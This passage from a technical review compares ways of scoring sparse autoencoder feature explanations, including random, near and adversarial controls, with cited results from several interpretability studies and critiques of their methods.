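Using more controls would remedy the small sample but raise the cost. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, detection with 3,327 controls would cost about $19,600 per 100,000 features, slightly more than token-by-token simulation with only 100 examples.

Embedding scoring, which ranks excerpts by their similarity to the explanation, is far cheaper. A random excerpt is non-activating for almost all features, so an evaluator can use the same excerpts for every feature and convert each one into a vector only once. At the price Paulo and colleagues assume, $0.13 per million tokens, converting a corpus of 10 million tokens, or more than 300,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, would cost $1.30. Each additional explanation then requires only one new vector and a comparison with the stored ones.

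A judge that uses less compute makes more mistakes. Paulo and colleagues compared the scoring methods with human ratings of 81 explanations and found a rank correlation of 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding scoring. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant excerpts. Among 3,327 controls, it would produce about 33 false positives unrelated to the explanation's breadth, compared with about three controls that really contain "stop". Even a perfect explanation would seem to have a precision of only 1% in ordinary text.

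Oikarinen and colleagues had the same problem with paid human raters, who mislabelled about 13% of images. They asked several raters about each image and combined the answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that the image showed the concept. If that probability is 1% and the raters make independent errors, one "yes" raises it to 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. This method cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five. It would probably help less with a language-model judge, because a model asked the same question three times is likely to repeat its mistakes.

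### Oversampling likely errors

A cheap judge is more useful for deciding which excerpts a better judge should read. The evaluator oversamples excerpts on which the explanation is likely to fail and weights the results back to ordinary text. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing excerpt $x$ under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ is its actual probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

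Here $h(x)$ is the quantity to be averaged, which for the false-positive rate is 1 if the better judge wrongly labels a control "yes" and 0 otherwise. The formula works for any sampling scheme that gives every excerpt some chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $|h(x)|\,p(x)$, which here means drawing only the excerpts that the better judge gets wrong. These aren't known in advance, so the cheap judge has to predict them.

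Suppose a corpus has a million excerpts. The "stop" feature fires on 100 of them, and another 900 contain "stop" without activating it. A cheap judge using the broad explanation flags 10,000 of the non-activating excerpts, including 810 of those 900. The evaluator then gives the better judge 100 random excerpts from the flagged group and 100 from the rest. A typical result would be:

| Group | Non-activating excerpts | Controls drawn | Excerpts each control represents | False positives found | Estimated total |
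|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 989,900 | 100 | 9,899 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 100 / (100 + 800), or 11%, close to the true value of 10%. If the evaluator had drawn all 200 controls at random, they would have had about a one in six chance of finding any false positives.

The method's weak point is the 90 excerpts with "stop" that the cheap judge missed. There is about a 1% chance that one of them turns up among the 100 unflagged controls. That one excerpt would count as 9,899 false positives and push the estimated precision below 1%. The estimated number of false positives is correct on average, but most samples give a slight underestimate and a few give a large overestimate. Flagging more excerpts reduces this risk, but the better judge then has to read more of them to find the same number of errors.

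Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling images according to the neuron's squared activation, without using a model that takes little compute to guess which images matched the explanation. This was less efficient than their main method but much better than uniform sampling. But it wouldn't help an evaluator find false positives for an SAE feature if the feature's activation is zero on every control, because the controls would all have the same chance of selection.

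## Near controls and how far scores fall

Random controls rarely include the text that a slightly too broad explanation wrongly covers. Near controls are more likely to include it, but text can resemble the activating examples in several ways, and each kind of resemblance produces different controls.

### Four ways to find near controls

The table gives a made-up example of what each rule might find for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

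| Rule for choosing the control | Possible control | What a wrong "yes" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the same key token | "the bus stop by the school" | The explanation leaves out necessary context |
| Has a similar embedding | "never give up on your dreams" | The explanation describes a meaning, but the feature responds to particular words |
| Activates a feature with a similar decoder direction | "she can't quit smoking" | The explanation also fits a feature that the model treats similarly |
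| Activates a feature that often fires on the same excerpts | "don't worry about it" | The explanation fits something that merely accompanies the feature |

The simplest way to find near controls is to search for a shared token. The evaluator notes which token the feature usually fires on and looks for excerpts that contain it but don't activate the feature. This needs no extra model, and such excerpts are easy to count, so the evaluator can reweight the results to match their frequency in ordinary text. For some features, no such excerpts exist because the feature fires on its token in any context. EleutherAI picked out GPT-2 features whose activations came from 20 or fewer different tokens, put each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature still fired. A substantial portion of features in the early layers did. "The word X" is a complete explanation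 of such a feature, so a shared-token control has no error to reveal. The method also doesn't help much with features that respond to a topic or a style.

The evaluator can find near controls by converting excerpts into vectors, as in embedding scoring, and choosing the non-activating ones closest to the activating examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also use similarity to find sentences they call close negatives. They argue that explainers tend to write overly broad explanations, and that close negatives are better at proving such explanations wrong. Their similarity-based test revealed biases in existing methods. A bias toward breadth would be expected, since random controls barely penalise it. They also built an explainer that writes an explanation in separate components and refines it over several rounds, which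 they report improves quality.

An SAE's decoder directions can be used to measure how similar its features are. Two features whose directions have a cosine close to 1 push the rebuilt activations in nearly the same direction. To build near controls, the evaluator finds the features closest to the target, takes excerpts on which they fire, and discards any on which the target also fires. EleutherAI tried this because of feature splitting. In a larger SAE, several narrow features often replace one broad feature, and an explanation written for one of them may describe them all.

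When controls are chosen from decoder neighbours, the difficulty of the test depends on the SAE. An SAE with more features will probably have closer neighbours, so its explanations are tested against harder controls. A comparison between a small SAE and a large one could therefore give the large one lower scores even if its explanations were just as good. Choosing controls by shared tokens or embeddings avoids this problem, because the evaluator can define those without the SAE.

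McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes looking for features that fire on many of the same excerpts. Such features need not have similar meanings. For example, features for "goal" and "penalty" may both fire in most football reports. The rule would also miss features that have similar decoder directions but rarely fire on the same excerpt, as might happen with "don't stop" and "bus stop".

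### EleutherAI's neighbour test

EleutherAI tried decoder neighbours in 2024 and called the method neighbour scoring. For each feature, it found the ten features with the most similar decoder directions and used their top ten activating examples as controls in a detection test. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. When the controls came from more distant neighbours, accuracy rose again. EleutherAI concluded that the explanations weren't specific enough to distinguish very similar contexts.

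It also pointed out a flaw in the test. Similar features often fire on the same text, and nobody had removed the controls on which the target feature also fired. Under the mislabelling formula, mislabelling alone could lower balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50 only if every control were an activating example. If only half were, a score of 0.50 would mean that the judge was also at chance on the other half.

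But the formula assumes that mislabelled controls look like typical activating examples, and these controls may have looked more like activating examples than the feature's own did. They were the neighbours' strongest examples, while EleutherAI's detection test drew the feature's own examples from its whole activation range, including weak activations. Suppose the judge answers "yes" to 70% of the activating examples, 10% of random controls and 90% of mislabelled controls. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.80 on random controls and 0.40 on mislabelled ones, so mislabelling 75% of the controls would be enough to lower overall balanced accuracy to 0.50.

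The recovery in scores with distance doesn't help separate the two causes. More distant neighbours fire on less similar text, which makes the controls easier, but they probably also fire alongside the target less often, which makes the labels more accurate. The experiment is decent evidence that near controls lower scores, but poor evidence that explanations are no better than guessing on them.

### Random and near controls on eight models

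*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes a cleaner comparison, using one SAE from the middle layer of each of eight language models. For each SAE, it uses 100 features drawn at random from those that fire, and the 100 most important ones, meaning those whose removal most worsens the model's predictions.

An explainer wrote one sentence about each feature after seeing up to 30 activating examples. A different model then judged up to 50 new activating examples from across the feature's range, 50 random inactive examples, and up to 50 inactive examples on which another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. It scored each example by the log-odds of "yes" over "no", and the researchers calculated an AUC against each set of controls. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, took turns as explainer and judge.

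The feature, the explanation, the judge and the activating examples were the same for both control sets, so any difference in AUC comes from the controls. The table shows the average AUC for the randomly drawn features. (The paper's own tables label these columns "Control", but the word refers there to a comparison group of features, not to control text.)

| Model | Features in the SAE | Qwen explains: random controls | Qwen explains: near controls | Mistral explains: random controls | Mistral explains: near controls |
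|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
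| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

All 16 scores are lower on near controls than on random controls. The average falls from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen explaining and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral explaining. These drops remove 30% to 40% of the explanations' lead over guessing. With Qwen explaining, the average drop of 0.115 is slightly larger than the 0.110 gap between the best and worst of the eight models on random controls.

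The two pairings also differ less on near controls. Qwen as explainer with Mistral as judge scores 0.035 higher on average than the reverse on random controls, but the two averages are within 0.003 of each other on near controls. The experiment can't show whether the advantage on random controls came from the explainer or the judge, because both changed at once.

Scores fall least for GPT-2 and most for Gemma-2-9B in both pairings. SAE size could explain this, since the GPT-2 SAE has about a fifth as many features, so its nearest neighbours are probably less close. The researchers didn't test this, and Pythia-6.9B is an exception. Its SAE is tied for the largest in the table, but its scores fall less than Gemma-2-2B's in both pairings.

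When Qwen writes the explanations, Gemma-2-9B drops from first place on random controls to joint fourth on near ones, and GPT-2 moves from seventh to third. These changes mean little, because third and seventh place are only 0.009 apart on near controls. When Mistral writes the explanations, the order of the eight models hardly changes. GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B swap places, and Gemma-2-9B is fourth on both kinds of control.

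The paper gives no confidence intervals for near controls. Its only intervals are for differences between two kinds of SAE, measured on the most important features with random controls. These extend about 0.04 to 0.07 on either side, so gaps of 0.01 between models are too small to distinguish from noise. The falls in score are more reliable, because each one compares two scores for the same features and nearly all go in the same direction.

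These falls are much smaller than the one EleutherAI found, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. EleutherAI did much of its work on GPT-2 SAEs with about 131,000 features, more than 40 times as many as the GPT-2 SAE here. It also used only the neighbours' strongest examples and didn't remove those on which the target feature fired.

### Important features and a comparison that changes

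The paper is mainly about a problem with how SAEs handle very large activations. In most of these models, a few enormous values make one direction account for nearly all of the variation in the activations. A standard SAE uses dozens of features to rebuild that direction, and in the worst-affected models these dominate the list of most important features. The paper's remedy, called bypass, is to remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards.

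Across both kinds of SAE, both groups of features and both pairings of explainer and judge, the AUC is lower on near controls than on random controls in 63 of 64 comparisons. The exception is the most important features in the standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose AUC rises from 0.586 to 0.625 when Mistral is the explainer. When the roles are reversed, the AUC for the same features falls from 0.521 to 0.509. The rise may be chance, but it may also reflect a weakness in using decoder similarity to choose near controls. If two features both help to rebuild the dominant direction, their decoder directions will be partly alike even if they fire on unrelated text, so controls chosen this way may not be very near.

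GPT-2's most important features score 0.470 on random controls and 0.411 on near controls when Qwen writes the explanations. Both scores are worse than guessing. The score on near controls means that the explanations fitted text from similar features better than text from the features they were written for.

Scores for Llama-3.1-8B's most important features fall only slightly with near controls, from 0.835 to 0.780 when Qwen writes the explanations and from 0.831 to 0.779 when Mistral does. Scores for the model's randomly drawn features fall by 0.144 and 0.092, respectively. Many of the important features may be among the 62 in this SAE that fire almost exclusively at the start of a text. That pattern is easy to describe exactly, and similar text is unlikely to confuse a judge told to look for it. The tuberculosis test held up against harder controls for much the same reason.

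The paper's main text reports that bypass raises the scores of the most important features in five models, whichever model explains the features. The scores behind that claim use random controls. The next table shows the AUC gain from bypass for those five models, including results with the near controls from the paper's appendix.

| Model | Qwen explains: random controls | Qwen explains: near controls | Mistral explains: random controls | Mistral explains: near controls |
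|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.11 | 0.00 |

When Qwen writes the explanations, bypass still helps on near controls, but by less. When Mistral writes them, the average gain shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, and only Pythia-1.4B keeps its full improvement. A reader who saw only the near-control results for Mistral would probably conclude that bypass makes little difference to how well the features can be explained. Part of the change may come from the controls themselves. Each SAE has its own decoder neighbours, so the standard and bypass features were scored against different near controls.

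### What "inactive" means in this experiment

Each example in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* consists of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it. The paper doesn't specify whether the feature has to be inactive on all of a control's tokens or only on the target. If only the target counts, some controls contain an earlier activation. A judge that answers "yes" to one of those would lose points despite being right about the excerpt.

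This could be common. In the GPT-2 SAE, about 64 of 3,072 features fire on each token, so the average feature fires on about 2% of tokens. If activations were independent across tokens, that feature would fire at least once in the 32 earlier tokens of about half of all excerpts. For Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 features, the share would be 13%. Clustered activations would lower these shares. But the problem would affect random controls as well as near ones, and it would be worst in the smallest SAEs.

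If no random controls were mislabelled, mislabelling alone could explain the falls for randomly drawn features only if between 20% and 47% of the near controls really activated the feature. Those shares are high but possible for text on which a similar feature fires, so some of the fall may come from wrong labels. Repeating the test using only controls on which the feature never fires would measure how much, and it would take little work because the activations of every token are already available.

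### One explanation for many features

Near controls taken from other features test whether an explanation picks out one feature or describes several. McCann uses the term *descriptive collision* for different features that have the same explanation. The evidence comes from 722 features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers labeled them by hand and used only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features at 18 places in the two models, and 82% of the features share their label with at least one other.

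Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. A label provides 6.65 bits on average, which leaves its reader 2.85 bits short, equivalent to still having to choose among about seven features.

The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary SAE. McCann acknowledges that the collection includes many Gemma features from the same conceptual region, which makes repeated labels more likely. Many of the collisions are also between features in different layers or even different models. A feature for plural nouns in layer 5 and another in layer 12 may track the same thing at two stages of processing, and neither label is wrong. Collisions also occur within one SAE, which is more troubling. For example, ten features at a single place are labeled "she", and nine are labeled "he".

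A detection score with random controls can't reveal any of this. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 for every one of the 101 features, because random text that doesn't activate the feature seldom activates its namesakes either. McCann therefore proposes a *discrimination score*, which works as follows:

1. Record which excerpts in a reference corpus activate each feature.
2. For the feature being explained, $f$, find the $k$ features whose firing overlaps with it most. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of excerpts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
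3. For each of these neighbours, $g$, draw $m$ pairs of excerpts. One excerpt in each pair, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$. The other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give the judge the explanation of $f$ and have it rate how likely each excerpt is to activate the feature.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher rating, and average this over the neighbours.

If $J(t)$ is the judge's rating of excerpt $t$, the score is

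$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big].$$

Apart from ties, this is an AUC with near controls. It avoids the flaw in EleutherAI's test because the controls are chosen so that none activates the target feature. With McCann's suggested values of 8 neighbours and 4 pairs each, the judge reads 64 excerpts per feature, compared with 200 in the main comparisons of Paulo and colleagues, so the amount of reading isn't a serious obstacle.

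McCann expects the explanation "plural nouns" to score about 0.5 against another feature that it describes equally well. But the formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that answers a plain "yes" to both excerpts would produce a score of 0. Counting ties as half, as AUC normally does, would give the intended 0.5.

A more basic limitation is that the procedure selects the activating examples as well as the controls. Suppose $f$ and $g$ each fire on 100 excerpts and share 80 of them, giving a Jaccard similarity of 80 / 120, or 0.67. All the examples of $f$ must then come from the 20 excerpts where $g$ doesn't fire, and those may be unusual or weakly activating. The closer two features are, the fewer excerpts remain, and if they fire on exactly the same text, none do. The score measures how well an explanation separates two features on text where only one of them fires, which is narrower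 than how well it describes the feature.

McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same explanation, a simpler correction that needs no judge. This is much too crude. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009, but changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would exempt it from the penalty. Machine-written explanations are often whole sentences that rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing. The discrimination score doesn't depend on wording in this way, but McCann didn't run it or any other test with a language-model judge, so there are no results yet to compare with those from decoder neighbours.

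### What a low score on near controls means

The main objection to near controls is that they may require a distinction no short explanation could express. If two features differ only in some arbitrary way, any short explanation of one will also fit the other, and the score will be low no matter how good the explainer is. The "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" is an example.

Three words could be enough to identify one feature among 131,000, since that takes about 17 bits and three words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand could carry almost 30. But a label can separate two features only if people have words for the difference between them. The notes on some of the labels in McCann's data show that they sometimes do. Various "plural nouns" features have notes restricting them to algebra or to scientific text, and adding those few words to the label would separate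 them. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have one that hedges the label with a word such as "mostly" or "except". Another note places a "plural nouns" feature mainly in one grammatical position but adds that the pattern may be spurious, so even an expert with all the activations at hand could not decide whether there was a real difference to describe.

Showing the explainer near controls to get more specific explanations can backfire. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this on features of image models in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They showed the explainer images that activate a feature alongside images that don't, and varied how they chose the inactive images. For near controls, they took the image's internal representation, reduced the concept in it, and looked up the closest real images. They tried two versions of this search. A judge then used the resulting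 label to sort new images.

The table shows the average F1 with GPT-4.1 as the explainer, as a percentage.

| Non-activating images shown to the explainer | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Near (two versions) | 58.6 and 59.7 | 64.1 and 63.4 | 61.7 and 61.8 |
| Generated to differ only in the concept | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

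Labels written with near controls were worse than those written with random controls, and even worse than those written with none. On the faces, a second explainer, Qwen3, also did worse with near controls than with random ones, but better than with none. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the concept are rare, so a near image will usually differ in some other way too, and the explainer may describe that difference instead.

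Generated images worked best for faces, where a program can remove a hat or a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the image. They did badly on the other two sets. It isn't clear what the counterpart of an image of open water would be. Text has the same difficulty. Deleting "don't" from "don't stop" gives an excellent near control, but no similar edit works for a feature that responds to formal writing.

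These results are about writing explanations rather than scoring them. The final test also did not use near controls, so the labels may have become better at close distinctions while getting worse at ordinary ones. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an explainer can use a low score on near controls to improve.

The judge may also cause low scores by failing to apply a distinction that the explanation states correctly. An evaluator could check this with a variation on Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test in which the odd one out is a near control. If the judge could find the control from the examples alone, a low score with the explanation would suggest that the explanation is at fault. If the judge couldn't find it, a better-worded explanation would probably not help.

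Another objection is that near controls make explanations look less useful than they are. When Qwen writes the explanations for Gemma-2-9B, they have an AUC of 0.833 on random controls and 0.675 on near ones. If text like the near controls made up 2% of all non-activating text, removing it would raise the AUC on random controls only from 0.833 to 0.836. The right figure for ordinary text is therefore 0.833, and quoting 0.675 would be a form of spectrum bias that understates how well the explanations work.

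The lower figure matters more to someone who uses explanations to choose between features. For instance, researchers who want to change how a model handles plural nouns might search an SAE's explanations for "plural nouns" and find a dozen candidates. They need to know which one fires on the text they care about. Nearly all ordinary text is irrelevant to that choice, so an explanation can score well on random controls and still not help them if it doesn't distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

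## Controls chosen to defeat the explanation

An *adversarial control* is an example that the evaluator searches for or writes to make the explanation fail. Near controls resemble the activating examples, but the evaluator picks them without looking at the judge's answers. Adversarial controls can expose errors that random and near controls miss. They also change what the score means, because the evaluator includes them on the basis of the explanation's failure.

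### Four ways to find a failure

Evaluators can use four main procedures, which differ in how freely they choose the text.

The most restricted method searches natural text. The evaluator runs the judge on a large pool of excerpts that don't activate the feature and keeps those the judge most confidently predicts will activate it. For the explanation "the word *stop*", many of these would be excerpts that mention bus stops or stop signs. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection, judging 100,000 controls costs about $6 per explanation. The controls are all ordinary text, but the search can only find failures that the pool contains.

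Another procedure edits activating text until the feature stops activating. Starting from "we don't stop for lunch", the evaluator changes one word at a time, runs the model after each change, and keeps the smallest edit that brings the activation to zero while the explanation still fits. Replacing "don't" with "can" should be enough. Because the two sentences differ by one word, the pair shows exactly what the explanation leaves out. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, gave an AI agent a tool for writing such pairs. An edit can also land in one of a feature's arbitrary gaps, as replacing "sharp" with "short" would for the "starts with S" feature. The pair then shows a fault in the feature, not the explanation.

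A language model can also write counterexamples from scratch. It writes text that fits the explanation, and the evaluator checks whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia's method explained one feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not fire on either.

In the most powerful procedure, an agent repeats that test, revising the explanation after each failure. Han and colleagues' system starts with four explanations of a feature, writes a test text for each, reads the activation, then accepts, rejects or changes the explanation. For the contraction feature, it settled on "can't".

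They compared the results with Neuronpedia's explanations on 120 features from three models. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, the rate at which new text written from the explanation activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The score for predicting activations on held-out text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain came on the task the loop itself performs, which is writing text from an explanation and checking whether it activates the feature. The smaller gain is a better guide to how much the explanations improved for ordinary text.

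### An attack on "reasoning" features

Several research groups have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. They usually found them by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with other text, and picking the features that fired more on the former. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to prove such interpretations wrong. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

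They first selected features in the usual way, by comparing activations on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 excerpts of general web text. The reasoning texts were either worked mathematics problems or general questions with written-out reasoning. For each feature they computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the spread of its activations. They kept the 100 features with the largest values for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

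General web text serves as the random controls here, and it differs from worked solutions in much more than reasoning. A feature that fires on "wait" or "let us" would pass this test. The selected features also separated the two kinds of text only weakly. In one model, the 100 features with the highest AUCs averaged only 0.667. A feature that tracks reasoning should show up with both reasoning datasets, but the two had only 11 to 32 of each hundred features in common across the six layers compared.

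Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. They then encode $h$ with the usual sparsity penalty $\lambda$, using a dictionary that contains all the right directions. The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every coefficient and sets anything smaller to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. Each of the others has a typical size of 0.1, so most of them vanish, and the code keeps at most 5.4% of the squared length of that part. This is a simplified model of encoding, not of how an SAE trains, but it shows how sparsity can favor a word over the varied behavior that accompanies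 it.

In the first attack, Ma and colleagues inserted a feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text, usually three tokens in a 64-token text. If the insertion raised the feature's activation, they counted the feature as at least weakly driven by tokens. Between 45% and 90% of features met this test in the 14 main combinations. With their tests on other models and selection rules included, the range is 43% to 96%.

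Those percentages include small effects, starting at a *d* of 0.2, and use whichever of eight ways of inserting the tokens worked best. With 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2, even in the best of eight attempts. But if activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a text with the tokens activated the feature more strongly than one without them only 56% of the time. Large effects, with a *d* of at least 0.8, occurred in 23% to 66% of features in the main combinations and in at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

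The second attack used counterexamples written by a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, against up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination. The model saw the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning texts, and proposed what the feature detects. It then worked in rounds:

1. It wrote five texts without reasoning that should activate the feature. Such a text counted if its activation exceeded half of the highest activation recorded on reasoning text.
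2. It wrote five paraphrases of reasoning texts that should leave the feature silent. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum.
3. It stopped once it had three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds, and classified the feature using all the evidence.

Ma and colleagues treat the feature as a test for reasoning, so they call the texts in step 1 false positives and those in step 2 false negatives. When the explanation is being tested instead, the names swap. If the explanation is "reasoning", a paraphrase that doesn't activate the feature is an adversarial control, because the judge answers "yes" although the feature doesn't fire, which lowers specificity. The texts in step 1 are activating examples that the explanation doesn't cover, so they lower sensitivity.

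To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and keep its activation when a paraphrase changed only the style. None of the 248 features met these criteria, and neither did any of 117 from three additional models. One feature responded to first-person planning such as "I need to" and "I should". It fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf but not on a plainly worded calculation of how long four erasers last at one a day.

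### Would a genuine feature have passed?

The paper does not report testing the procedure on a feature already known to be genuine, so the result of 0 out of 248 could mean either that none of the features tracks reasoning or that the procedure rejects almost everything.

The stopping rule is quite harsh, because even a feature that behaves correctly on 90% of the written texts of each kind would usually fail. Ten rounds allow 50 texts of each kind, and if each is an independent attempt, the writer would find three texts of each kind that the feature gets wrong about 79% of the time. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75% failed within two. A feature that is right 90% of the time would fail that quickly less than 1% of the time, so the speed of the failures is better evidence against these features than the fact that they all failed.

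The labels are a more serious problem. A text counts as a success based on its activation, which is measured exactly, but its label as reasoning or not comes from the model that wrote it. One text labeled as having no reasoning describes somebody who checks the recommended tire pressure and needs "to figure out which tire looks low", which many people would call reasoning. Some of the paraphrases turn a plan into a statement of fact, so a feature that tracks reasoning perhaps should not activate on them.

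Researchers could test for both problems by replacing the feature with a group of people who mark whether each text contains reasoning, as a genuine reasoning feature would. The language model would then attack the group's answers in the same way. If the model still achieved three successes of each kind, the procedure or its labels would be at fault.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. Features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning could still exist, and a model's reasoning could be spread over many features.

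Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, present evidence on the other side. When they amplified their reasoning features, performance on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.2% and the model's reasoning became 20.5% longer. They also found these features only in models with reasoning abilities. Ma and colleagues object that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then check its work, even if the feature represents only the word. In their own small trial, they amplified three features and described the changes as minimal or slightly harmful. But accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature and to 20.2% for another, which is more than slight harm. Amplification changes what a model writes, so neither trial can establish what the features respond to.

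### Letting explanations compete

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test several explanations of the same feature against one another. For each explanation, their system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, and runs them all through the model. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, including detection F1 and the difference in activation between the two groups of texts. It then revises the explanations based on where they did worst. The loop ends when the budget runs out, or when the same explanation stays on top, its average rank stops improving noticeably, and new controls reveal no further failures. If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports both.

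Each original explanation was ranked against up to four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Both results are close to that rate, though Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take them as a consistent improvement over the original explanations. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first only 64% of the time, which suggests that its typical revision was worse than the original.

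One of their examples is more convincing than the totals. The original explanation of a feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, while the revisions added that the text is informal French. New texts written to fit the original explanation activated the feature no more than their controls did. Texts written to fit the best revision activated it more than their controls did, by 2.5 times the spread. The detection F1 rose only from 0.89 to 1.00, a difference of one missed example in a test with five activating examples and five controls.

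The same example shows a weakness in the method, since an explanation's result depends heavily on which texts the language model happened to write for it. Two of the revisions describe informal French and technology in nearly the same way, yet the difference in activation is 2.24 times the spread for one and −0.72 times for the other. The wording can hardly account for that gap. The more likely cause is the texts, which the model wrote separately for each explanation.

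### Why the worst controls always give a bad score

A judge with an excellent explanation might be wrong on only 0.1% of controls, or about 100 out of 100,000. If the evaluator scores the explanation on only the 50 worst of those errors, specificity is 0, compared with 0.999 on the whole pool. With a sensitivity of 0.90, balanced accuracy is then 0.45, which is below chance. An explanation that fails on 10% of controls, a hundred times as many, would also get a specificity of 0 on its own worst 50. This is like measuring a medical test's specificity only on healthy volunteers who have already had a false positive result.

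Whether an explanation fails this test depends on the size of the pool. At an error rate of 1%, the evaluator needs about 5,000 controls to find 50 errors, and at 0.1% it needs about 50,000. Delphi's default corpus has more than 300,000 excerpts, enough for any explanation with a true specificity below about 0.9998 to get a measured specificity of 0.

The 50 errors prove that counterexamples exist and show what kind they are. If all 50 are about bus stops, the explanation needs to mention the negation before "stop". But the score doesn't measure how often such text occurs, because the evaluator discarded the 99,950 other controls that would show it.

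Selecting controls that the judge appears to get wrong also concentrates mislabelled ones. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 excerpts really activate the feature, perhaps because the evaluator cut them from longer passages and didn't run the model again. If the judge correctly labels 90% of these "yes", they add 180 apparent errors to the 100 real ones. Mislabelled excerpts then make up 64% of the apparent errors, though they are only 0.2% of the pool, and the judge may well be most confident about them.

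### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

Researchers who test language models have argued about the similar practice of building test sets from questions that an existing model got wrong. Some researchers did this because, by around 2020, models were matching people on standard benchmarks for language understanding while still making mistakes that no person would make. They either filtered a larger set of questions or asked people to write questions until the model failed.

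Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that filtering out whatever an existing model already handles makes a test harder without making it a better measure of the skill. The filter can remove an essential part of the task, and a later model could then lose that ability without the test detecting it.

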